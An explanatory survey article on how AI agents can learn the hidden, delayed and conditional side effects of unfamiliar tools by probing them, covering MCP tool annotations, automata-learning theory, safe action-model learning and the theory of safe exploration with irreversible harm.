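# How AI agents learn the side effects of unfamiliar tools by experimenting

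## Tools, effects and probes: the basic terms

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps to reach a goal. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions. Agents act through tools, and a tool is anything outside the agent that it can operate, such as a command, a program interface (API), a web form or, for a robot, a physical implement. Agents regularly meet tools they have never used, often with sparse or outdated documentation, and one way to cope is to try a tool before relying on it. Researchers in planning, robotics and AI safety have asked how much such trials teach an agent about what a tool changes, including changes nobody requested.

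As documented, the invented tool `archive(folder)` moves a folder to storage. It also does three things that the documentation leaves out. It cancels the folder's sharing links, so colleagues who relied on them lose access. It erases the folder from storage after 30 days. When storage is full, it deletes the folder instead of moving it. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up a shared drive. The agent calls `archive` on a folder of old contracts and gets back "success".

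The *state* is the full condition of everything the tool acts on, whether or not the agent can see it. For `archive`, that includes the folders, their links, the free space in storage and any pending deletion dates. An *effect* is a change in the state caused by using the tool, and a *side effect* is an effect the user did not ask for. The user wanted the contracts in storage, so the loss of the links is a side effect. It is also a *hidden effect*, because the tool's *response* (what it reports back to the agent) does not show it. The erasure is a *delayed effect*, which appears only some time, or some steps, after the call. It is also hidden and a side effect. Deletion instead of moving is a *conditional effect*, or context-dependent effect, which occurs only in some states, here those where storage is full. Whether an effect is a side effect depends on the request. If a user archived folders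 to cut off outside access, losing the links would be an intended effect.

A *precondition* is something that must be true for the tool to work. For `archive`, the folder must exist and the agent's account must have permission to move it. If either condition isn't met, `archive` returns an error and changes nothing. If storage is full, `archive` still works but does something else, so free storage is not a precondition.

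An effect is *irreversible* if no later action available to the agent can undo it. Deleting contracts is irreversible for an agent without access to a backup, even if an administrator could restore them from one. How a tool makes a change is a poor guide to whether the change can be undone. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) counts sending an email as destructive. Sending one only adds an item to a mailbox, but the sender cannot make the recipients forget what they read. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an offer that the sender later withdraws. The withdrawal does not undo anything the supplier has already done in response to the offer.

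Before touching the contracts, the agent could create a test folder, share it, archive it and look at what happened. This is a *probe*, a use of a tool to learn what it does rather than to get a task done. The agent adds what it learns to its *action model*, the record of each tool's preconditions and effects that it uses to predict what a call will do. Roboticists use a related idea, the *affordance*, which is what an object or tool lets a particular agent do in a given situation. For example, `archive` affords folder storage only to an account with the right permission.

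### Why a response is not an effect

Many language-model agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for listing and calling them. The project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a completed call returns content, such as text, images or structured data, and a flag named `isError`. The standard has no field that lists what the call changed. The tool's programmer decides what the content includes, and "success" usually means only that the code finished without an error the programmer chose to report. The agent would get the same message whether `archive` had cancelled no links or forty.

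A "success" response also doesn't settle whether the requested effect happened. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes cases in which a server returned a success response although the underlying tool had failed. An effect can also happen without the caller receiving confirmation. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent pays an invoice and the payment goes through, but the acknowledgement never arrives, so the agent tries again and pays twice. Trofimov and Novikov therefore keep separate records of events in the world and of what the caller observed. "Unknown" can appear only in the caller's record, because the payment itself either happened or did not.

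Measuring effects directly takes much more access than an agent normally has. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, did it for the 128 functions in a widely used set of simulated services, which includes a file system, a messaging service and a trading account. They compared snapshots of the state before and after running each function. Of the 128 functions, 79 never changed anything in a successful call and 49 did. One of the 49, `cd`, which changes the current directory, altered only a private variable that the benchmark's own checker never compares. The method worked because the researchers controlled the simulators and could read nearly every variable in them. An agent that calls `archive` has to make its own before-and-after comparison using other tools, such as one that lists sharing links, and it can compare only what those tools display.

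### Where an agent's knowledge of a tool comes from

Documentation is the easiest source of information about a tool's effects, but its quality varies. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used a language-model checker to compare each tool's description with its code. They counted a description as inconsistent if the tool did something different from what was described or had undisclosed effects. They found that 1,907 tools (9.93%) had inconsistent descriptions and another 11.3% had no description. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in about a quarter of the inconsistent descriptions. For example, one tool was described only as saving generated code to a file, but it also changed the file's permissions.

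That comes to about 470 tools, under 3% of those with a description to check. This is probably an undercount, since each tool was counted only under its main fault, even when it had several. The checker had 96% precision and 97% recall on a test set of real tools. Kovalenko and Redchych report that none of the 128 descriptions in the simulated services they studied contains a warning to the model about a deletion, an outgoing message or a payment.

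General knowledge from training fills some of the gap. A language model's training data includes many commands named "archive", so the model would reasonably predict that this one moves the contents without deleting them and can be reversed. That prediction is useful most of the time, but for this tool it is wrong in the ways that matter. Models can also rely too heavily on names. Kovalenko and Redchych cite earlier work which found that models overfit to the function names in their training data, and so masked the names during training.

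The remaining source is the agent's own probes. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why an agent might need them. Some tools, such as `archive`, have simple, describable behaviour that nobody documented correctly. Others, such as search engines or tools that themselves run on a language model, are too complex for even their makers to describe fully, so better documentation would help only partly. In the hardest version of one test, the researchers disguised the function names and removed the descriptions, so the agent could learn little about the functions except by trying them.

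A probe's advantage over the other two sources is that it tests this particular tool as it runs now, but the agent learns only about the effects it thinks to check. The other sources can suggest what to check. For example, an agent that knows from training that shared folders have links has a reason to check those links after its test.

### The Model Context Protocol's annotations

MCP also gives tool authors a short, standard way to declare effects. Besides its name, description and input format, a tool can carry *annotations*, including four true-or-false fields. The definitions below follow the Model Context Protocol's Python reference, *mcp_types*. The last column gives the values an honest author might choose for `archive`.

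| Field | Meaning if true | Default | Honest value for `archive` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | true, if a second call finds no folder to move |
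| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | debatable: storage is internal, but outsiders lose their links |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false. By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside its own system. The program running the agent can use these values to skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, or retry an idempotent one after a failure (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

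All four are hints because a tool's author writes them and the protocol does not check them against the code. A server's operator can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how anyone could use a flag they cannot trust. The compromise was to keep the flags and require programs to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. For guarantees, the post points to network controls and sandboxing.

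Many tool authors leave the fields out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 tools found at least one field on 74.0% of them, but 45% of the tools in the census came from a single publisher that fills in all four fields on every tool. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%, much closer to the 41.2% in the random draw. Only 12.9% of all tools in the census had a `destructiveHint` and were not marked read-only, which is the only case where that field has meaning.

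An agent would learn little about `archive` even from full and honest annotations. Its `destructiveHint` would be true, but so would that of a tool that wipes the whole drive on every call. No field specifies what changes, when, or under what condition. Developers can put such details in the free-text description, and the specification recommends this for one kind of delayed effect, the expiry of a temporary object that the tool creates, such as a shopping basket. An interest group within the Model Context Protocol project is considering annotations on responses as well, which could in principle let `archive` report the links it had just cancelled. Agents might not act on such information, though. In one test by Kovalenko and Redchych, effect hints made no measurable difference to any of eight models.

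### Two formal pictures

Theorists usually describe a tool with a *state-transition model*, in which each action moves the world from one state to another. The model lists each action's preconditions and effects, including any conditions on which the effects depend. The preconditions for `archive` would be that the folder exists and that the agent has permission to move it. If storage has room, the action moves the folder there and sets it to be deleted in 30 days, but if storage is full, it deletes the folder immediately. The links stop working in both cases.

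Delayed effects can be described in the same terms if the state includes the deletion date. The call sets the date immediately, and the erasure is a later transition that happens without the agent. Delayed effects are therefore hard to learn partly because the agent can't see the date. If it could, it would not have to wait a month to learn about the erasure.

In the *partially observable* version of the model, the agent never sees the state itself. After each action it gets an observation, such as a response, a directory listing or a camera image, and many different states can produce the same observation. The agent can at best keep track of which states are still possible, and perhaps how likely each is. A good probe rules some of them out. If the agent cannot see how full storage is, the same call on the same kind of folder will sometimes move the folder and sometimes delete it, seemingly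 at random. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) points out that when two states need different actions but look identical through the interface, more reasoning cannot guarantee the right choice. The agent needs new information, for example from a tool that reports free space.

Even someone who can see everything can miss a conditional effect. Kovalenko and Redchych called each of their simulated functions from up to 40 sampled starting states per service, stopping after 20 successful calls. They labelled a function idempotent if repeating a call never changed anything further, but they describe this as evidence, not proof, because the function might behave differently in a state they didn't sample. Proofs about what probes can reveal depend on how many states an agent must try and which differences between states it can detect.

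### Three questions about probing

Whether trials give an agent a reliable account of a tool comes down to three questions, and `archive` causes trouble for each.

*Can probes reveal the effect?* If the agent shares its test folder before archiving it and checks the link afterwards, it will find that the link no longer works. It will learn of the erasure only if it can see the deletion date or comes back after 30 days. It will discover the deletion case only if storage happens to be full during the test. An agent that archives an empty, unshared folder and looks only at the response would miss all three effects.

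Probes can cause harm. Trying `archive` on the real contracts could destroy them. A test folder is safer, but to learn what `archive` does when storage is full, the agent would have to fill storage that other people may be using. *Safe exploration* is learning by trial while keeping the risk of unacceptable harm during the trials below a limit. One approach is to run probes in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy or imitation of the environment, where they cannot change the real one. Another is to use an *impact measure*, a number for how much the agent has changed the world. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward, the score the agent learns to maximise, to discourage side effects.

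Knowledge in an agent's action model prevents harm only if the agent consults it before making a call that could cause harm. For example, an agent can learn that archiving a folder breaks its sharing links, then an hour later archive a folder that a client is still reading.

Some of the evidence on these questions comes from mathematical proofs, robots that handle unfamiliar objects, and agents in simulated worlds. The rest comes from tests of language-model agents, measurements of sandboxes, and incidents in which deployed agents misjudged what a tool would do.

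## What experiments on a tool can reveal in theory

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, which uses thought experiments to study how much someone can learn about a machine without opening it. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. The experimenter presses buttons, each press moves the machine to some state, and each state shows an output. Moore proved that no finite experiment is enough by itself to identify such a machine. For any such experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs, even though a longer experiment could tell the two apart.

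A file-saving tool could behave exactly like a harmless one for 1,000 calls and then delete the user's data on the 1,001st. After 1,000 calls, an agent would have the same evidence whichever tool it was using. Inspecting the files more carefully wouldn't help, because the only difference so far would be a counter inside the tool. One more call would expose this tool, but not one that deletes on its 1,002nd call. So any number of calls without an observed side effect can't prove by themselves that a tool has none. To conclude that, the agent has to assume something about the tool, and much of the theory since Moore concerns what experiments can prove under each assumption.

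### A known limit on hidden states

One such assumption is a limit on how many states the tool has. Suppose an agent knows that a tool has at most *n* states, that nothing else changes them, and that it can always see whether the data is still there. If it makes the same call *n* − 1 times and the data survives, it can repeat that call forever without losing the data. Counting the starting state, the tool has passed through *n* states, all with the data intact. If they were all different, the tool has no state in which the data is gone. If one came up twice, the tool is in a loop of these states and will stay in it.

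The tool with the counter has 1,002 states, one for each number of calls from 0 to 1,000 and one for after the deletion. An agent that knew this limit would need 1,001 clean calls, but the 1,001st call deletes the data. The limit is also useful only if it is small. A ten-bit counter is enough to hide this deletion. A tool whose behaviour depends on 20 yes/no facts can have 1,048,576 states, and ordinary software depends on far more than 20.

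For a tool with several commands, the order of the calls matters too. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, gave an algorithm, L\*, that recovers the whole machine for such a tool using two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner chooses a sequence of calls, runs it from a fixed starting state and sees the outcome. In an *equivalence query*, it submits a complete model of the machine to a teacher, who either confirms the model or supplies a counterexample, a sequence for which the model predicts the wrong outcome.

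L\* keeps a table in which each row is a sequence of calls and each column is a possible continuation. Take the sequences "share the folder" and "share the folder, then archive it", with "open the link" as the continuation. The link opens after one and fails after the other, so the two sequences must lead to different states. Sequences that agree on every continuation tried so far count as leading to the same state. When adding one more call to any row leads only to states already in the table, the learner builds a machine from the table and submits it in an equivalence query. Each counterexample forces the learner to split what it had treated as one state. A machine with *n* states therefore needs at most *n* equivalence queries, as *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) notes. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially with *n* and the length of the counterexamples.

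No teacher is available for an unfamiliar tool. In *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, Ron and Rubinfeld (1997) use an earlier result of Angluin's about combination locks to explain what goes wrong without one. A lock with two buttons and a combination of 20 presses has 1,048,576 possible combinations. Every wrong one gives the same output, so the learner can only keep trying. Ron and Rubinfeld add that no efficient learner can tell such a lock from a one-state machine that never does anything. The same difficulty can arise when testing whether a tool is harmless.

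In practice, engineers build a substitute for the teacher. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) describes how this produces an approximate model of any black-box system. One way to answer an equivalence query is to run random sequences on the real system and compare the results with the model's predictions. A mismatch is a counterexample. If there is no mismatch, the learner has only statistical evidence that the model is right. Ron and Rubinfeld note that a version of L\* learns efficiently if the model only has to be right on most sequences drawn from some fixed distribution. The agent can then expect its model to be usually, but not always, right in situations like the ones it tested.

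Even membership queries are hard to make, because each one must start from the same state. For `archive`, that would mean restoring the folder, its links and the free space before every experiment. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, showed how to learn a machine without resetting it. A *homing sequence* is a fixed series of calls whose responses reveal which state the tool has ended up in. If a `toggle` command returns "on" or "off", one call is enough to show the switch's current setting, even if the agent didn't know the previous one. Moore had already shown that for a known machine with *n* distinguishable states, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls are enough to find out which state it ended up in, or 45 calls for ten states.

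Rivest and Schapire's learner starts without a model of the tool, so it has to build the homing sequence as it goes. It runs several copies of L\*, each of which treats a different state as the starting point. After each experiment, the learner runs the homing sequence, uses the output to identify the tool's current state, and continues with the copy that starts from that state. It still needs the teacher to provide counterexamples.

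Ron and Rubinfeld's method needs neither a reset nor a teacher, but it works only for machines with a small *cover time*. This is the number of random calls after which the learner has at least an even chance of having visited every state, wherever it began. An agent can use a homing sequence to find out where it is, but not to return to an earlier state. A small cover time requires that random calls eventually lead back from every state. A tool that can permanently delete something has no finite cover time, because no series of calls leads from "deleted" to "not deleted". The guarantee therefore excludes all irreversible effects, which are the ones an agent most needs to know about.

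### Permitting only what every model agrees on

An agent may not need to identify the tool completely, because it could keep every model that fits its data and call the tool only when all of those models predict the same result. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, worked out how to do this for tools whose effects do not depend on conditions. They call an action model *safe* if every action it permits would succeed in reality and lead to exactly the state the model predicts.

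One learner starts from recordings of successful runs that show the full state before and after each action. It treats everything that was true before every recorded use of an action as a precondition, and it lists only the recorded changes as effects. For example, suppose a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package, drives to C and unloads. The package was at B when the truck left A, so the learner makes that a precondition for driving from A to B. A second run in which the truck makes the same drive with the package elsewhere removes that precondition.

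This caution also protects against some hidden effects. Suppose every recorded use of `archive` was on an unshared folder. The learner has never seen `archive` break a link, so its model does not list that effect. But "the folder has no working links" was true every time, so the learner has made it a precondition. The model therefore allows `archive` only on unshared folders, which have no links to break.

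Stern and Juba point out that no finite number of recordings guarantees the exact model, which is the same problem Moore found. Their model is still safe from the start, because with no data it permits no actions, and more data only makes it more useful. For ten actions and 20 yes/no facts, their formula gives about 7,900 recorded runs as enough for 95% confidence that the model can solve at least 95% of new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the recordings. Safety doesn't depend on where the new tasks come from, because the model permits no action in situations the data doesn't cover.

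Such a learner never explores, however, because Stern and Juba rule out any action that might fail. Someone else, such as a human operator, has to produce the recordings. An agent that probes a tool to extend its model risks causing harm in the process, and research on safe exploration studies this risk.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) tracks an optimistic model as well as the cautious one. The optimistic model permits everything the data has not ruled out, so its plans can fail, but if it allows no plan, none exists. The two models converge as examples accumulate. Failed calls help them converge, since a failure shows that some condition missing at the time is a precondition. I expect the calls that only the optimistic model permits to be a good guide to what an agent should probe next, since they might work but nobody has shown that they do.

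### Effects that depend on a trigger

Stern and Juba's method can go wrong when effects are conditional. For example, a version of `archive` might delete a folder only if the folder is shared *and* storage is full. Suppose the recordings show `archive` moving an unshared folder when storage was full and a shared folder when storage was free, without deleting either. Since the two cases differ in both respects, the learner drops both conditions. It then permits `archive` on a shared folder when storage is full, which deletes the folder.

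Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, extended the approach to such cases with an algorithm called Conditional-SAM (PDDL is a standard language for describing planning problems). They call the condition that sets off an effect its *antecedent*; "trigger" is a plainer word for it. The algorithm rests on three assumptions:

- The learner sees every relevant fact before and after each action, without errors.
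- For each action, a given result has only one trigger. A trigger can be "the folder is shared and storage is full", but not "the folder is shared or storage is full".
- No trigger involves more than some number of facts, which a person specifies in advance.

The worked example for Conditional-SAM has three unnamed yes/no facts and allows triggers of at most one fact. The facts could be "the link works", "the user is an administrator" and "storage is full". Before the action, the link works, the user is an administrator and storage is not full. Afterwards, the only visible change is that the link has stopped working. Conditional-SAM applies four rules to this single observation.

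| Rule | General form | What follows in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Not a precondition | If something was false before a successful call, the call does not require it | `archive` does not require a broken link, an ordinary user or full storage |
| Not a result | If something is false after the call, no trigger that held before the call produces it | No condition that held makes a broken link work, removes administrator rights or fills storage |
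| Must be an effect | If something became true, a trigger that held before the call produced it | The link broke either unconditionally, or because it was working, the user was an administrator or storage had room |
| Not an antecedent | If something became true, no condition that was false before the call is part of its trigger | Neither an ordinary user nor full storage is the trigger for breaking the link |

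Seven possible triggers (no condition, or one of six values) and six possible results make 42 pairs, a few of them trivial. This one observation eliminates 15 of the pairs. Nobody has tried the tool with storage full, for example, so full storage might still cause `archive` to remove the user's administrator rights. After one observation, the learned model therefore permits `archive` only in the exact situation already observed.

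With more data, the learner can permit an action while still unsure of the trigger. Suppose it knows that a link breaks either when the folder belongs to another team or when storage is full, but not which. The link will certainly break if both conditions hold and certainly survive if neither does. If the link is already broken, it doesn't matter which condition is the trigger. The learner permits the action in these three cases and refuses when the link is intact and exactly one condition holds.

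Mordoch and colleagues prove that the resulting model is safe, given their assumptions. Their motivating example is a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. A safe model would never permit the treatment for those patients. If sleep deprivation could also cause the reaction, the effect would have two alternative triggers, and the algorithm would not apply. Mordoch and colleagues leave that case to future work because the number of possibilities becomes too large to handle.

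They also tested the algorithm on six standard planning domains. Its models solved every test problem in three of them, and in one of the three a single recorded run was enough. In the other three, they solved 25%, 16% and none of the problems. In the two domains with partial success, the learned models permitted at least 99% of what the real ones did, so the learning had mostly worked. Mordoch and colleagues suspect that the learned conditions were too complicated for the planning software, which often ran out of time or memory. In one of these domains, more training data even reduced the share of problems solved, because it added an action with complicated effects to the model.

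### How many samples triggers can require

Mordoch and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that has to guarantee safety needs many samples in the worst case, and that this number can grow exponentially with the number of facts in a trigger. For *F* facts and triggers of *n* facts, their lower bound contains the factor (*F*/3*n*)^*n*. With 300 facts, this factor is 100 for single-fact triggers, 2,500 for pairs and about 37,000 for triples.

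The proof sets up a situation in which old data never shows whether a new case is safe. There is a panel of flags, of which exactly *n* are up at any time, and a row of alarms, all but one of which are already ringing. The agent has to use a tool without setting off the silent alarm. In each earlier trial of the tool, either a different set of flags was up or this alarm was already ringing, so nobody could have noticed the tool setting it off. The data therefore fits equally well whether the tool is harmless or sets off this exact alarm when this exact set of flags is up. A learner that guarantees safety must refuse to use the tool, and must keep refusing until it has seen most of the combinations of tool, flags and alarm.

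A common mistake in testing is to try a tool when the side effect in question is already present. If an agent archives a folder whose link is already broken, it can't find out that `archive` breaks links.

If a tool's behaviour might depend on 20 yes/no facts, there are 40 possible triggers that involve one fact, since each fact can be true or false. There are 760 that involve two facts and 9,120 that involve three, for a total of 9,920. If a trigger can involve any number of facts, there are nearly 3.5 billion. The 20 facts together can be set in 1,048,576 ways, and a trigger that involves all 20 occurs in only one of them.

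An agent that can set the facts itself needs fewer than 9,920 probes to cover the short triggers, because every probe tests many triggers at once. Each full setting satisfies 1,350 of the 9,920. A particular three-fact trigger has a one-in-eight chance of holding in a random setting, so 91 random settings have at least a 95% chance of including every trigger of up to three facts at least once. This assumes that the agent would notice the effect each time. The shortcut is unavailable in the worst-case proof, where the learner gets its situations from a fixed source and each situation contains only one set of *n* raised flags. Choosing experiments can therefore greatly reduce the number of probes needed, and some learning systems, such as the robot learner OHCAM, choose their own.

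Once a probe has set off a harmful effect, the agent can find the trigger in few further calls, but many of them may repeat the harm. The agent returns to the harmful setting and changes one fact at a time. If the effect disappears, that fact is part of the trigger. For a three-fact trigger among 20 facts, this takes 20 more probes, and 17 of them cause the harm again. Long triggers are much harder to find by random probing. A particular ten-fact trigger holds in one random setting out of 1,024, so the agent needs about 3,070 random probes for a 95% chance of setting it off even once.

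### Rare effects and the 3/*n* rule

An agent that can't list the relevant facts can still estimate how often a tool causes harm. Suppose a call causes harm in a fraction *p* of the situations in which the agent would use the tool. If the agent probes the tool in *n* of these situations, drawn independently at random, the probability that no probe causes harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is close to *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to about 5% when *pn* = 3. So after *n* probes without harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/*n*. Stern and Juba use the same approximation to show that, with enough recordings, a learner will probably see every commonly used action.

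After 300 probes without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1%. The true rate could well be zero. But a tool that causes harm in 1% of calls would still get through 300 probes without harm about one time in 20, and an agent that then used it 1,000 times a day would cause harm about ten times a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 probes without harm, and even that bound may be too high if the harm is losing someone's only copy of a contract.

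The rule fails when the probes and the real uses come from different situations. Suppose an agent archives 300 test folders on an afternoon when storage is half empty. In real use, storage is full 5% of the time, and `archive` then deletes the folder. The real harm rate is therefore 5%, five times the 1% upper bound given by the rule. Because storage was half empty in every probe, all 300 gave no more information than a single probe about how the storage level affects `archive`.

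If the agent knows how much of its real use the probes left out, it can correct the bound by assuming the worst about that part. With 5% uncovered, a bound of 1% becomes 95% of 1% plus the full 5%, or about 6%. More probes of the same kind will never bring it below 5%. In practice, the agent often won't know what the probes left out.

Probes may also depend on each other. The tool that deletes data on its 1,001st call passes 1,000 probes, which suggests that the chance of harm per call is at most 0.3%, but the next call is certain to do harm. The calls are not random draws, because each one advances the counter. Storage that fills up over the month has a similar effect. Probes on separate fresh copies would be independent, but the agent would never see the effects of accumulated use.

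Safe action models handle changes in the situation better. If storage was never full in the data, the learner keeps "storage has room" as a precondition and does not archive when storage is full. This works only if the learner can see whether storage has room.

### Hidden and delayed effects

If the agent can't see the whole state, it has to work out what happened while also learning how the tool works. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (Amir and Chang, 2008) handles this by keeping every combination of state and action model that fits the observations. Its example is a locked door and three keys, one of which fits. The agent tries key 1. If it sees the door open, it knows that key 1 works. If it can't see the door, three combinations remain. Either the door is unlocked and key 1 fits, or the door is still locked and the right key is 2 or 3. Looking at the door later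 gives the agent evidence about what its earlier action did.

An explicit list of these combinations quickly becomes too long, and can run to billions of entries with only five yes/no facts. Amir and Chang instead store the possibilities as a logical formula, and they learned some action effects exactly with more than 100 facts. Some of their fast methods exclude conditional effects. Others require that different starting states always lead to different results, which rules out deletion, since two folders with different contents look the same once they are gone. The strongest guarantees on running time also require the agent to observe each fact every few steps on average, which is impossible for the pending deletion date in `archive` if no tool ever displays it.

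A probe can't reveal an effect that occurs after the probe ends. `archive` erases folders after 30 days, so an agent that watches its test folder for a week gets the same evidence as it would from a tool that keeps folders forever. Running 300 week-long probes instead of one doesn't help. This is Moore's argument with days in place of calls, and the solution is similar. If the agent knows that no effect takes longer than 30 days, it can watch for 30 days. Without such a limit, it can't rule out a later effect, however long it waits.

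When a late effect appears, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions caused it. An agent that takes 50 actions a day has taken 1,500 in the 30 days before a folder vanishes. If two actions together could be responsible, there are more than 1.1 million possible pairs. The agent could repeat half of the possible actions, wait 30 days to see whether the effect recurs, and then halve the remaining possibilities again. For 1,500 actions, this takes 11 rounds, or 330 days. With 11 isolated copies of the environment, the agent could run all the rounds at once and finish in 30 days, provided a single action caused the effect. It is often easier to use each tool on its own test folder and leave one folder alone, so that the folder that vanishes identifies the tool. That doesn't work for effects on something shared, such as an account that gets suspended.

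Delay can also mislead a learner that compares the state before and after each action. Suppose the archived folder disappears while the agent is listing files. By the rule "must be an effect", Conditional-SAM would conclude that listing files can delete folders. Its proof of safety doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the learner sees every relevant fact, and the deletion date was hidden. The error might become apparent later, when listing files in what looks like the same situation deletes nothing. No model of the permitted kind can explain both results, which suggests that the learner's description of the state is missing something.

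### How far the worst cases apply to real tools

The impossibility results mostly depend on a tool built to defeat the experimenter. Few programmers write software that waits for a secret sequence of 20 commands or counts to 1,001 before deleting anything. Programmers who deliberately make behaviour conditional usually have a reason, such as a full disk, a missing permission or an expired trial, and I'd guess that most such conditions involve only a few facts. For triggers of fixed size, the number of samples that Conditional-SAM needs grows polynomially with the number of facts. Mathematics can't establish that real triggers are short, but tests on business software with hidden triggers provide some evidence. A malicious author can also build the combination lock on purpose, and then the worst case applies.

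Reversible tools are easier to learn in theory as well as safer in practice. Ron and Rubinfeld point to a large class of machines with a small cover time, which is the expected number of random steps needed to visit every state. This class includes machines in which every step has another that undoes it. An agent could learn a machine in this class by trying things more or less at random. The cover time is small relative to the number of states, so an agent could manage a settings page with five independent switches, which has 32 states, but not one with 20 switches, which has over a million, unless it can treat the switches separately.

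Documentation helps because it narrows down what to test. If a manual correctly names the four facts that can affect the outcome, each true or false, an agent can try all 16 settings. Those 16 probes cover every possible trigger, including any that involves all four facts, as long as each effect is visible and not already present. If the manual is incomplete, the agent can still vary the facts it lists and add others that similar tools depend on, such as free space or the number of previous calls.

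The result is then only as reliable as the list. Shi and colleagues found undeclared side effects in under 3% of the tool descriptions they checked, so a typical description probably won't mislead the agent in this way. But if the same rate applies, an agent that uses 50 tools is likely to have at least one with an undeclared side effect, and it can't tell which one from the 16 clean probes if the missing fact never varied.

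## Learning without causing irreversible harm: the theory of safe exploration

Moore's experimenter could press any button on the machine without worrying about damage. Suppose instead that an agent finds two unmarked buttons, one that backs up a database and one that permanently erases it. In one possible world the left button erases the database, and in the other the right button does. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it presses a button.

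Until the first press, any rule the agent follows must behave the same way in both worlds. If the agent presses left first with probability *p* and right with probability 1 − *p*, it erases the database with probability *p* in one world and 1 − *p* in the other. These add up to 1, so the risk is at least 50% in one of the worlds. An agent that never presses either button is safe in both worlds but never learns which button erases the database. An agent that presses a button only 10% of the time still has at least a 5% chance of erasing the database in one of the worlds, and it learns nothing the other 90% of the time.

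Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call their version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They describe three groups of assumptions that theorists use to get around it. The first is that every error is recoverable, for example because someone restores the database after each trial. The second is prior knowledge, such as knowing one safe button. The third is help from someone who knows what the buttons do. An agent that probes a tool with possible irreversible effects needs at least one of the three. Stern and Juba's cautious learner, for example, relies on recordings of successful runs.

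### Agents that must try everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Every mistake is then recoverable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption and proves what happens to a very ambitious kind of learner.

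Their main theorem is about agents that are *strongly asymptotically optimal*. In every environment that a computer program could simulate, the expected future reward from such an agent's behaviour converges, with probability 1, to the best achievable from the situation it is in at that time. This standard is lenient in that an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal if nothing it could do would get it out.

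The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings the agent close to the maximum reward forever. Under these assumptions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either ends up destroyed or reaches a point where it has no real chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it was incapable of self-destruction.

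The proof starts by supposing that the agent gives up on some plan after ten tries. Another computable environment would have looked exactly the same so far, but in that one the eleventh try leads to maximum reward forever. The agent would fail to become optimal there, which contradicts its guarantee. So an agent with this guarantee must try every plan infinitely often, in every situation that keeps recurring. If each try carries at least some fixed risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving them all is zero.

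Such agents exist in theory. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed one called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Its probability of exploring falls towards zero, but the theorem still applies because exploration can become rarer without ever stopping. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* explores only about 14 times in its first million steps, yet infinitely often in the long run. A similar theorem covers agents that only have to perform optimally on average over time.

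The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns a prior probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. In a simplified example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 at first but may switch to 1 at some unknown time. The agent assigns a prior probability of 50% to the switch never happening. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for ignoring it, so the agent tries it. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the switch never happens rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring for good.

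An agent that stops exploring isn't necessarily safe. It will accept a risk of destruction if the expected gain is large enough, and what counts as large enough depends on its prior. Other agents avoid this problem because they can rule out hidden states with very high reward in advance, or because they aim only to do as well as a mentor.

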